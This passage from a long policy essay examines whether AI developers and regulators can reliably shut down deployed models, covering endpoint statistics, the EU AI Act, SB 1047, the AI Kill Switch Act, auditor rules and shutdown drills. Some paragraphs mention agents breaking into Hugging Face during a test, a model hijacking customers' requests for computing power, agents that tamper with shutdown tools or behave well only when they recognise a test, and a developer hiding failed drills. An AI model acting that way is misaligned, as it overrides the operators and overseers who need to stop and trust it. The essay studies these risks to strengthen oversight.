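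O'Brien and his co-authors recommend that developers settle this beforehand through contracts that require any partner holding the weights to carry out the developer's decisions. They also point out that a cloud company acting alone may be able to remove a model altogether, but only the developer can restrict particular features.

### One switch or a thousand

Software reaches a hosted model through an endpoint, an address that accepts requests. A popular model has many endpoints. AWS lists two kinds for Fable 5, one of which has a separate address in each region, and other cloud companies have their own.

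Suppose the model has 1,000 endpoints, and a stop command works on each with probability 0.999. If the failures are independent, the chance that every endpoint stops is the product of the separate chances:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If a model runs on 1,000 endpoints and a shutdown command has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each, at least one endpoint will keep running about 63% of the time. To be 99% sure of stopping them all, the developer would need a command that fails only about once in 100,000 attempts.

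Even one surviving endpoint out of 1,000 could be harmful. Developers normally use routing software that sends requests away from broken servers and towards working ones. During a shutdown, the same software could direct customers' requests to the endpoint that was still running. That endpoint could not serve every customer, but it might still serve the control-room agent.

Checking whether each endpoint has stopped, and trying again if it hasn't, raises the chance of stopping everything to 99.9%, provided the second attempt is as reliable as the first and fails independently. But real failures are often not independent. An endpoint that ignored the first command because of a software bug will probably ignore the second, and so will every other endpoint with the same bug. In the extreme case, all 1,000 endpoints stop together 99.9% of the time and otherwise all keep running. Complete success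 is then more likely than with a single attempt and independent failures, but a failure is much worse because it leaves every endpoint running instead of a few.

A central control avoids most of this arithmetic. If every request has to pass through one gateway, the developer can block the model there with a single setting and deal with the individual servers afterwards. If the developer and four cloud partners have one gateway each, and each gateway works with probability 0.999, all five work about 99.5% of the time. But a gateway can only block requests that pass through it. A test inside the developer's own network may not use the customer gateway, and OpenAI's agents were in such a test when they broke into Hugging Face.

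With expiring credentials, each server needs a fresh permit from a central service every ten minutes, say, and stops running the model if none arrives. The developer switches the model off by no longer issuing permits, which works even on servers it cannot reach. This is slower than using a gateway, because a server with a new permit can run for another ten minutes, long enough for the faulty agent to take 1,200 actions. One-minute permits would cut this to 120 actions, but then any fault in the permit service that lasted longer than a minute would shut the model down for everyone. The best arrangement is probably a gateway for speed and permits for whatever the gateway misses. A contract could require the cloud partner's servers to use the permits too.

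Two disruptions at OpenAI on 25 July 2026 show that a fault in one central service can disrupt several products, and that a faulty update can return after engineers remove it. According to OpenAI (2026), a faulty configuration update broke an internal service that handled logins and other functions, causing errors for users of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the company's programming interface for about 50 minutes. The services recovered after engineers removed the update. But a bug had kept the company's deployment system from blocking the update properly, so an automated process reinstalled it and caused another 34 minutes of disruption.

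A shutdown could fail if the developer stops the model's servers but leaves the model on the data centre's list of what should be running. Large data centres use software that compares this list with what is running and restarts anything missing, so it may restart the model within minutes. Whoever checks the shutdown should therefore check again later.

### Measures short of a full shutdown

The developer often does not need to stop everything. O'Brien et al. call the alternatives "deployment corrections" and sort them into five classes.

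| Class of measure | Examples | What it could do about the sensor fault |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block some accounts, or serve only an approved list | Cut off electricity companies and keep everyone else |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of requests per hour | Slow the agent down, so that it does less harm before someone steps in |
| Capability limits | Filter outputs, or limit how far the model can act alone | Let the agent recommend switch operations but not carry them out |
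| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, or limit which tools the model can call | Forbid control of power networks |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power, delete it, or bar its return until an outside review | Stop the model for every customer |

The developer can combine these measures and reserve the harsher ones for worse incidents. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) took up the idea the following year and stressed that it depends on continuous monitoring and on thresholds for using each measure. By 2026 the phrase had appeared in Congress, in the House text of the AI Kill Switch Act, whose operative section has "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in its title. The bill does not cite the 2023 paper, but the term almost certainly comes from it, directly or indirectly.

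The bill's own list of measures ranges from throttling the system to disabling a capability, suspending the system, and shutting it down. The list also includes moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system, which the paper treats mainly as a way to soften the other measures. Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring this range of measures. This is a weakness, because a company that can only turn its model fully on or off will hesitate longer before turning it off.

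The paper is limited as evidence because it adapts cybersecurity practice to AI and its three worked examples are invented. The examples are still useful for showing where a sensible measure can go wrong.

In the first case, criminals and political groups misuse a model after the developer loosens its hourly limits. The developer restores the limits for everyone except a list of approved customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. This seems right, because the electricity company did nothing wrong and its agent is working properly.

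In the third case, one running copy of the model hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power, and about 15% of answers become unrelated to the questions. An automatic limit cuts off nearly everyone but again spares the essential customers, who keep receiving wrong answers until the night staff conclude that there has been a hack. The staff shut the model down without knowing the cause and only later trace the hack to the model itself. An approved list keeps the model available to critical services, but it also means they are the last to be disconnected when the model is faulty. For the sensor fault, the developer should disconnect the electricity companies first.

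The staff in that example act without waking the chief executive because their written plan authorizes them to. That authority may be more useful than any single tool in the table.

Reverting to an earlier version is attractive because customers keep a service. It works if the fault came in with the latest update, as in the control room, and if the agent's instructions still suit the older model. If the developer does not know where the fault came from, the older version may have it too. In that case, O'Brien and his co-authors would withdraw both. A substitute can also bring back, unnoticed, whatever the shutdown was meant to remove. The report behind the government's order described Fable finding security flaws, and in June 2026 Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, the model it offered as a substitute, could find the same ones.

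### What a stop costs the people who depend on the model

Ordinary outages give some idea of how a shutdown would affect customers, who may not care why a model is unavailable. On 9 June 2025, a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. Full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because engineers had no emergency tool to reconnect the servers quickly.

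A partial failure like this can stop an agent partway through a task. If a switching sequence needs ten requests in a row, each fails 25% of the time and the software never retries, only about 6% of sequences will finish. Most software does retry, so most agents would only have slowed down. But a deliberate shutdown that stops some endpoints before others will look much the same to a customer, and stopping them all at once might be easier for the customer to handle.

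Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* counted 22 incidents in the twelve months to 3 September 2026, totalling 22.5 hours, or about an hour each. These figures are rough because the site relies partly on users' complaints. They suggest that businesses that depend on ChatGPT have regular experience of coping without it for an hour, but not for a week.

The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported that OpenAI's platform had 900 million weekly users in July, 10 million of whom used agents. A shutdown order for one model would not necessarily affect all of them, but it could affect more people than most national emergencies do.

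The June withdrawal made Fable unavailable for more than 18 days, nearly 20 times the total ChatGPT downtime that Outage.Report counted in a year. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions failed on several companies' platforms at once.

Even so, customers were fairly lucky, because Fable was only three days old, so few of them could have rebuilt their work around it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. O'Brien and his co-authors noted that Microsoft and Meta had also withdrawn two early chatbots, Tay and Galactica, before other businesses came to rely on them, after 16 hours and three days respectively. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model as more products depended on it. It would be much harder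 to decide to withdraw a model that hospitals and power companies had used for two years.

Bringing a model back takes work too. Anthropic restored its own services first, and customers of the big cloud companies had to wait a little longer. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* describes a developer who tried one type of AWS endpoint after the return and got an error in every region he tried, saying that the model did not exist. The cause may have been a setting on his side, but a company that plans to resume work on the day an order ends should allow for some delay.

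### A fallback for the control room

A contract with a second AI developer is only a partial precaution, because several developers' models can fail at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users on the morning of 3 September 2026, Grok for about three and a half hours. Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, blamed its data centre in Memphis and apologised to its unnamed "compute partners". ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes that Anthropic, Claude's developer, rents a large data centre from SpaceX.

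No one has confirmed a common cause. Some people suggested that users of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but OpenAI attributed its first disruption that morning to a routing error. Shared infrastructure and sudden surges in demand are still both risks. An electricity company may pay two AI developers without knowing that both rely on the same data center. And if the government orders the most popular model offline, its customers will turn to the same few substitutes within minutes.

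The control room therefore needs a fallback that works without an AI model. O'Brien and his co-authors suggest ordinary software or human operators for safety-critical customers, and want contracts to require such plans. For the first hour, the network's automatic protection and the engineer on shift should be enough, provided that the agent's software leaves the switches in a safe state when the model becomes unavailable. For 18 days, the company would need more engineers on each shift, all of them still in practice at running the network by hand. If it cannot afford that, it should probably give the agent less to do from the start.

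A second model that the company has tested on a simulated network can still be useful when the first is unavailable for a long time. The company should avoid switching automatically to whatever model is available.

That is hard because the agent's software may be unable to tell a safety shutdown from an ordinary outage. During OpenAI's July disruption, users saw error 503, the standard web code for a temporarily unavailable service. Willison's program got error 404, which means "not found", when Anthropic withdrew Fable. But the developer who tested AWS after the model's return also got a 404, as does anyone who mistypes a model's name. AI companies could agree on a separate code for a model withdrawn on safety grounds. The control-room software could then move to the licensed copy after a 503 and hand the switches to the engineer after a safety code. The Kill Switch Act would require a company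 to notify users of a shutdown order, but if the email arrived at 2:05 am, the agent could already have chosen its own replacement model at 2:01.

Many service contracts with developers promise that a system will be available, say, 99.9% of the time and give customers money back if it isn't. O'Brien and his co-authors recommend an exception for safety shutdowns, so that refunds do not push a developer into restoring a dangerous model too early. The electricity company should accept that exception, but it could reasonably ask for something in return, such as being among the first customers the developer telephones.

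## How a developer shows that the switch works

Suppose the developer in the electricity example moved some of its servers to a new data centre in March and forgot to connect them to its shutdown tool. The tool would seem to work because it would still stop every server on its list, but the forgotten servers would go on answering customers. Legislators have adopted or proposed six kinds of proof that a stop works, and some would be much more likely than others to expose this mistake.

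| Proof | Where it appears | Would it expose the forgotten servers? |
|---|---|---|
| A signed statement | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Only if the person signing asks for a test first |
| Documents | EU AI Act (from December 2027) | No, if they describe the system as it was in February |
| An internal check | EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Yes, if staff run the tool and compare the result with a complete list of servers |
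| An outside audit | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Perhaps, depending on whether the auditor tests the tool or reads about it |
| A live demonstration | California's November report (recommended) | Yes, if it includes the new data centre |
| An inspection after an order | AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Yes, but in the middle of an emergency |

The table lists the proofs from weakest to strongest. The inspection comes last because it is based on a real shutdown, but by then it is too late to fix the tool.

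A developer's statement that its switch works is weak evidence, even where false statements are illegal. California's SB 53, which is in force, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that had never tried its switch could at least argue that it had no reason to think the switch would fail.

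### The EU's paperwork

Other parts of the AI Act, not the European Commission's current text of Article 14, explain how a provider should prove that its stop button works.

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before selling it, and to keep the documentation up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include an assessment of the human oversight the system needs, a description of the oversight measures, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. The Act doesn't specifically mention testing the stop button. However, Article 9 requires tests to ensure that the system meets all the high-risk requirements, including those in Article 14, so documentation without a stop test would have an obvious gap.

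Article 13 requires the deployer's instructions to describe the oversight measures. This matters when the vendor of the control-room agent leaves part of the stop mechanism for the electricity company to set up, for example by telling it to give the agent a separate account that the engineer can disable. The vendor can test this on a simulated network, file the results, and have its paperwork in order even if the electricity company never creates the account.

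### Who checks the file

For most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring and critical infrastructure, the provider certifies its own system through a procedure the Act calls internal control. The provider's staff check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compare the technical documentation with the rules, and confirm that they designed the system as the documentation describes. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. A regulator can ask for the documentation later, but no outsider has to test the stop button before the provider sells the system.

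Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. Providers may certify these systems themselves only if they have fully applied the official European standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, a testing organisation that a government has approved for this work. The notified body can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. AI in products such as medical devices follows the product's approval procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

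This seems backwards for a stop button. A false match can do someone terrible harm, but the person checking it can usually ignore it. The control-room agent needs a stop button far more because it acts by itself, yet its vendor assesses its own system.

One reason to allow self-certification is that notified bodies have little experience with AI agents. Another is that a long queue for approval would delay safe products along with dangerous ones. Manufacturers also certify many ordinary machines themselves, but an inspector can check a press by pushing its button. Checking the control-room agent would take a copy of the agent and a realistic network to run it on. Knight Capital's self-assessment shows the risk of letting companies assess themselves.

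### The missing standard

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. Harmonised standards are written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. One of its drafts, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, so it will presumably contain any detailed rules on stop functions. The draft was still unfinished in October 2026, so providers can't rely on it yet.

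The only finished standard covers quality management, so it helps only indirectly. A company can have excellent procedures for planning tests and correcting faults and still leave out the stop button.

A useful oversight standard would require the provider to declare a maximum stopping time and define the safe state for each intended use. It would also require a test with the system under full load and the model not responding, because someone is likely to need the button in those conditions. If the final text requires only something as vague as "an appropriate means of interruption", the presumption of conformity will make matters worse, because a regulator who thinks a stop is too slow will first have to rebut it.

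### What SB 1047's auditor would have read

SB 1047 would have required more evidence than the EU does, though most of it was still paperwork. Developers would have needed a safety protocol and a yearly compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's first commercial or public use.

The signatory had to explain how they had verified compliance, including what they had read, what testing supported the statement, and which outsiders they had relied on. An officer who had never asked anyone to try the switch would have had little to report to the Attorney General about testing.

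In the yearly audit, the auditor would have had access to unredacted documents. It would have had to list every instance of non-compliance it found and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had any real power. The developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report.

Accountants distinguish between checking that a control is well designed and checking that it worked over a period of time. The bill required audits to follow best practice and state regulations, so California could perhaps have made auditors check that the switch kept working.

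The consequences for a developer that failed are less clear. The bill's largest fines, starting at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If an auditor had found the forgotten servers before either happened, the Attorney General could probably only have asked a court to order the developer to connect them. That is fair to a developer that made an honest mistake, but it gives developers little financial reason to check for such mistakes.

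The bill also required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate models, if the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. These companies didn't need a yearly audit and only had to keep records for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request. The proof that a copy of a model could be shut down could therefore have been much weaker for a copy in a cloud company's data centre than for one on the developer's own servers.

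In *Regulating the Future* (2024), an analysis of the bill, the law firm Gibson Dunn warned that making developers write risk assessments might violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. A federal appeals court had recently ruled against similar provisions in two other California laws. The firm thought that duties to take technical steps would probably survive. If so, California may find it easier to defend a law that requires a developer to switch its model off than one that requires it to write a risk assessment.

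### The federal bill inspects afterwards

The AI Kill Switch Act does not expressly require any test before an emergency. Read literally, the U.S. House text requires Homeland Security to verify a shutdown only after the company confirms that it has obeyed the order. If a company defied the order and kept quiet, the department would have no duty to verify the shutdown, though it could still investigate.

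The department could also subpoena documents and testimony beforehand, including the results of any drills. It might also be able to require testing in its annual rules, since the bill tells it to make companies "maintain" a shutdown capability, which is hard to do without ever testing it. But a Secretary who preferred not to burden the industry could leave testing out.

The 30-day grace period for technical defects makes more sense for drills than for emergencies, where it looks like a loophole. A company that discovers the forgotten servers during a drill and connects them within a month has not violated the law, so it has no legal reason to avoid testing. But the 30 days run from discovery, so a company that never looks for defects never faces the deadline. Congress could fix this by requiring a test every three months and keeping the grace period for any defects the test finds.

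The bill would exempt from public records laws the non-public information that companies submit. This is reasonable because a detailed account of how a shutdown fails would help an attacker, but it also means the electricity company might never learn that its supplier's last drill went badly. The department could publish the date and overall result of each drill without revealing much that an attacker could use.

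### California's new auditor laws

Before outsiders can check the switch, someone has to decide who is qualified and who pays them. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on this subject, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither mentions shutdown or requires a developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates the "independent verification organisations" that Newsom later suggested should check a kill switch. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming one and the procedures for losing the designation. A California Senate press release from the bill's author calls the framework voluntary. Developers do have one reason to take part, which is that in a lawsuit over harm that an AI system caused, a developer's audit to a recognised standard will count as relevant evidence, though it won't settle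 the case.

An earlier draft of the law would have set up a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, including advanced standards that went well beyond legal compliance, according to a July analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law leaves more to the auditors, who propose their own metrics and methods when they apply. One auditor might time a shutdown while another only reads the shutdown procedure, and a customer could easily mistake the two for the same service.

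AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires the agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell a "covered" AI audit without registering. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors that break the rules. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances \`Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that in September the governor ordered the agency to implement the new oversight laws faster.

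SB 813 defines a "covered" audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California law does not currently require a shutdown capability. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a consultant could sell developers a certificate for their kill switch without registering, as long as state law does not require the switch.

### Who pays the auditor

SB 813 lets auditors accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. The original version would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed the extension. An auditor could therefore approve a developer's switch in June and start working for the developer in July, if they didn't discuss the job until the audit was over.

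Repeat business is probably a bigger problem than jobs. Rif Saurous, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them (Lost Coast Outpost). A ban on conditional fees doesn't address this pressure, because a developer can pay the full fee for a harsh report and then hire a different auditor the next year.

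California's advisers recommended licensing auditors and suggested that the state might assign them to companies. Assignment seems the better remedy because it removes the developer's power to choose its auditor, which is the source of the pressure on auditors. But few organisations know how to test a system of this size, and a developer may be slower to share its private records with an unfamiliar auditor than with a firm it has worked with for years.

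The choice of auditor also matters less if the test is simple. An auditor who wants to please a client can describe a mediocre safety culture as "maturing", but would find it much harder to play down a test result showing that a model was still answering questions 47 minutes after the developer tried to turn it off.

### What developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. A company can decide not to release a model without being able to stop one that is already running in 20 data centres, so it was misleading for some headlines to call this promise a kill switch.

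The companies' own safety frameworks come closer. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version added the risk that a misaligned model might interfere with people's ability to shut it down. Anthropic's policy that year promised exercises to prepare for incidents such as having to pause training or restrict access to a deployed model in an emergency. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year. But none of the three companies appears to have published the results of a full shutdown drill, so outsiders can't tell whether a drill means turning off servers or just discussing a scenario.

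The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found weaknesses that would affect a shutdown even if the tools worked perfectly. It urged Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority and an independent audit, and OpenAI to prevent its leadership from overriding its safety advisers. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so it is likely to be demanding. Still, a company should be able to name someone with the authority to order a shutdown at any hour.

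The index rates OpenAI's external testing as strong, but no outside body appears to have published a test of whether any leading developer can stop a model everywhere it runs. Researchers have tested whether models resist being shut down, which is a separate question because even a model that never resists will keep running in a data centre that its developer has forgotten about.

The best public evidence is probably Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, because it was real and involved the company's customers. It showed that Anthropic could cut off its customers within hours, but not whether it could also stop copies running inside the company.

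### A drill, minute by minute

The hypothetical developer decides to test the switch itself. It runs 1,000 copies of the model on its own servers, and the cloud company runs another 40 under licence. The developer warns customers and sets up some test agents. At 2:00 a.m. on a Sunday, its duty officer orders everything to stop.

By 2:01, 990 of the developer's own copies have stopped. The last ten are finishing long answers and stop by 2:09. The cloud company's copies take longer because its night staff first have to find the right procedure. The staff stop 38 copies by 2:25 but miss two, which run until someone telephones at 2:47. The next day, an engineer finds that the test agents had scheduled 12 jobs before the drill and that three of those jobs ran despite the shutdown.

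The developer should record at least three results:

- **Time to last output:** 47 minutes. The average would be far more flattering, since nearly all the copies stopped within a minute. But if the control-room agent had been using one of the last two copies, at two harmful actions a second it would have taken 5,640 of them.
- **Share of copies stopped:** 96% after ten minutes, and 100% after 47.
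- **Jobs left running:** three out of 12. This covers only the developer's test agents. The electricity company would have to run its own drill to find out what its agent leaves behind.

The 100% figure is wrong. The developer forgot to connect 30 copies in the new data centre, so they are missing from the list it counted from. The true figure is 1,040 of 1,070 copies, or 97%, and the time to last output is still rising.

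To catch this, the developer needs a count that doesn't depend on the shutdown tool. It could compare its list with the data centres' electricity use or with its own computing bills. A better check is for an auditor to send the model a question every few seconds from ordinary customer accounts and record when the answers stop. Because routing software tends to send requests to servers that still work, a few persistent test accounts would have a good chance of finding the forgotten ones. The test is cheap, and the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's dashboard.

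Some drills should also time how long staff take to decide whether to stop the system, because that decision was the step that went wrong at OpenAI in June 2026. A drill that starts the clock at the duty officer's order measures only how long the stopping takes. The developer could instead send a false alarm to the staff on call and start the clock then, with a safeguard in case they do something drastic.

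### What twenty clean drills prove

The developer connects the missing servers, trains the cloud company's staff and runs 20 more drills. All 20 succeed, which is encouraging but weaker evidence that the switch works than most people would guess.

If a shutdown fails with probability p, and each drill is independent of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

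p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A system that fails about 14% of the time, or one time in seven, would still have about a 5% chance of passing 20 shutdown drills in a row. A developer whose system passes all 20 therefore can't rule out a failure rate that high at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 drills without a failure.

For a single drill, the formula gives 95%. If a developer demonstrated its switch once, to satisfy a law like the one California's advisers proposed, the statistics alone would rule out almost nothing. The demonstration would still be useful, because engineers know other things about the system. A first drill is also very good at finding mistakes that make failure certain, such as a tool that nobody has connected, though it is poor evidence about faults that appear one time in ten.

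Running 300 full drills is hardly practical. Even at ten minutes each, they would take the model offline for 50 hours, more than twice the downtime that Outage.Report counted for ChatGPT in a year. The developer would also change its software many times before finishing, and drills on earlier versions are weaker evidence about the current one.

Smaller drills can provide much of the evidence. The developer could stop one group of servers each night while the others take over that group's customers, and reach 300 drills within a year without anyone noticing. These drills would test the individual servers well, but not what happens when there is nowhere left to send the customers, or whether one command can reach every group at once, so the developer would still need a few full drills. The developer also can't count a full drill on 1,000 servers as 1,000 separate trials, because one bug could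 make all the servers fail together.

Failed drills have to count too. Suppose the developer actually ran 22 drills, failed two, blamed the failures on "configuration issues" and reported only the 20 successes. With two failures in 22 drills, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26%, nearly double the limit for 20 drills with no failures. A law that requires drills should therefore make developers register each one with the auditor before it begins.

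### Why a planned drill flatters the system

The formula works only if a drill resembles an emergency, and a planned drill usually doesn't. The developer will choose a quiet night, put its best people on shift and check the tool beforehand. The cloud company's staff will be standing by. In a real emergency, the one person who knows the procedure may be unreachable.

The decision to shut down is also too easy in a test. Everyone knows that the model will be back in an hour and that no one will lose their job for turning it off. In a real incident, a duty officer who is 70% sure of a fault on a weekday afternoon has to weigh the chance of a disaster against the certainty of annoying millions of customers.

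A drill also usually takes place while the rest of the system is working normally. In an emergency, whatever is making the model misbehave may also have damaged the login service or the network that carries the stop command. An agent with administrator access might have changed the shutdown tool's settings. An agent that winds down when asked may do so partly because it recognises a test, so at least some drills should cut it off without its cooperation.

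Unannounced drills would deal with part of this. The UK proposals for compulsory exercises at data centres would be stronger if someone other than the operator chose the date. Complete surprise would be reckless when hospitals and power companies depend on the model. The developer could instead tell customers which month to expect a drill and let the auditor pick the day, the hour and one thing to break beforehand. The auditor might disable the main login service or send the duty officer home. An electricity company could put an extra engineer on each night shift that month, and would find out whether its own fallback worked.

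## Whether shutdown duties reach copied, modified and stolen models

Even a perfect drill covers only the copies the developer can reach. The contractor's model in the depot and the stolen copy on the rented server would have kept running through all 20 successful drills, and nobody would have recorded a failure. A law can get those copies shut down only if it binds someone who can stop them.

The table compares one law and two bills. The EU's AI Act is in force, but its stop rule will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and the AI Kill Switch Act is pending in the US House.

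| Copy | Law | Who must be able to stop it, or supply a stop? | Can they? | Could an authority order it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system that uses it | Yes, for that system | Yes, through a recall |
| Hosted | SB 1047 | The developer | Yes | No |
| Hosted | Kill Switch Act | The developer, if it earns enough | Yes | Yes, after an incident |
| Licensed | AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system that uses it | Yes, for that system | Yes, through a recall |
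| Licensed | SB 1047 | The developer, if it "controls" the copy | Usually only with the cloud company's help | No |
| Licensed | Kill Switch Act | The cloud company or the developer, if it earns enough | Yes, if they cooperate | Yes, after an incident |
| Downloaded | AI Act | Whoever builds a high-risk system from it | Yes, for that system | Yes, if the regulator can find it |
| Downloaded | SB 1047 | Nobody, unless it runs in a very large data centre | Rarely | No |
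| Downloaded | Kill Switch Act | Nobody, unless a large company hosts it for others | Rarely | Only a large host |
| Stolen | AI Act | In theory, the thief | Yes, but the thief won't | Not in practice |
| Stolen | SB 1047 | Nobody, unless it runs in a very large data centre | Rarely | No |
| Stolen | Kill Switch Act | Nobody | No | Only for the developer's other copies |

The AI Act covers more kinds of copy than the American bills because Article 14 regulates the system, not the model. The engineer's stop button has to work whether her agent is using the hosted copy, the licensed backup or one the vendor downloaded. But the button stops only her agent, and the Act requires one only for high-risk uses.

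### Modified copies and the word "controlled"

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that the full-shutdown duty did not cover copies of released weights that other people used, because the developer did not "control" those copies. It adds that developers could decide how to perform a shutdown.

Whether the duty covered a modified copy presumably depended on who could switch it off, regardless of who had modified it. If the electricity company paid the developer to fine-tune the model on its network plans, and the result ran on the developer's servers, the developer would have needed to be able to stop that version as well as the original. If the contractor did similar training in the depot, the developer would have had no control over the result and so no duty to be able to stop it.

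The contractor would have had no duty either, because fine-tuning made someone a developer only if it cost more than $10 million. That threshold would have spared small companies, but the cost of fine-tuning has little to do with how dangerous the resulting model is. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), determined people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, far below the threshold.

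A developer would have found it harder to escape liability by formally handing control of its servers to a subsidiary. The California Legislature wanted courts to hold the whole corporate group liable if the developer had set up subsidiaries to purposely and unreasonably avoid liability, and if this would have frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages.

The EU treats modified systems differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it, substantially modifying it, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Substantial modification counts only if the system is already on the market or in use and remains high-risk after the change, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*. Roughly, a modification is substantial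 if the original provider did not plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's purpose.

Suppose the electricity company replaces the model inside the vendor's control-room agent with the contractor's version to cut running costs. If the agent is high-risk, the company probably becomes its provider. It then has to write the technical documentation, sign the declaration of conformity, and make sure, by testing, that the engineer can still stop the agent. The vendor is no longer the provider of that version, though it generally has to supply information and technical access.

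This seems right, because the vendor cannot test an agent it has never seen, and the company can stop the one it has built. But the company may not notice that its legal position has changed. Its IT department may swap the model to save money without realizing that this makes the company a manufacturer. The boundary is also hard to draw for systems that change every few weeks. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) is devoted to this problem.

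Article 25 applies to systems, not to models on their own. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a general-purpose model after someone else fine-tunes it. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidance treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

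Few modifiers will meet that test. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the contractor would have to use more than 10^25 to modify it. A single high-end chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need over 300 years to do that. The Act does not require a stop button for a model, so if the contractor did become the model's provider, the main effect would be that the Commission could ask it to recall the model.

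### The EU's open-source exemption

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption, as quoted in Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, does not cover systems placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems. It also does not cover practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as certain kinds of manipulation, or systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots.

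Under Article 14, a vendor that gives away a recruitment tool with its source code must therefore still provide a way to stop it.

If the contractor's software assigns repair jobs by distance and urgency, it is probably not high-risk and needs no stop button. If it assigns them according to how individual workers have behaved in the past, it probably falls under the employment heading of Annex III, and the contractor has to provide for a stop even though it downloaded the weights for free. This is easy to do, since the computer is in the contractor's own depot and has a power button.

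Open-source general-purpose models have a separate exemption. *Recital 104*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports excusing their providers from some transparency rules unless the model presents systemic risk. The most capable open models probably do, but even their providers have no duty to be able to stop copies that others have downloaded, which would be impossible anyway.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

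Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong open-weight model, shows the size of the problem. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of this flagship model in early November 2026, making it available for anyone to run independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

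According to a Chinese news report by 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, a comparison based on more than 17,500 real sessions with agents. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents, it scored 65.7%, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who lost access to Opus could therefore download a model that is about as good for at least some kinds of work.

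The model is far too large to run on a single consumer graphics card, because the file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Running the compressed version takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip per hour, they cost about $860 a day to rent. The contractor is unlikely to have such hardware in the depot, but a criminal group could easily afford to rent it.

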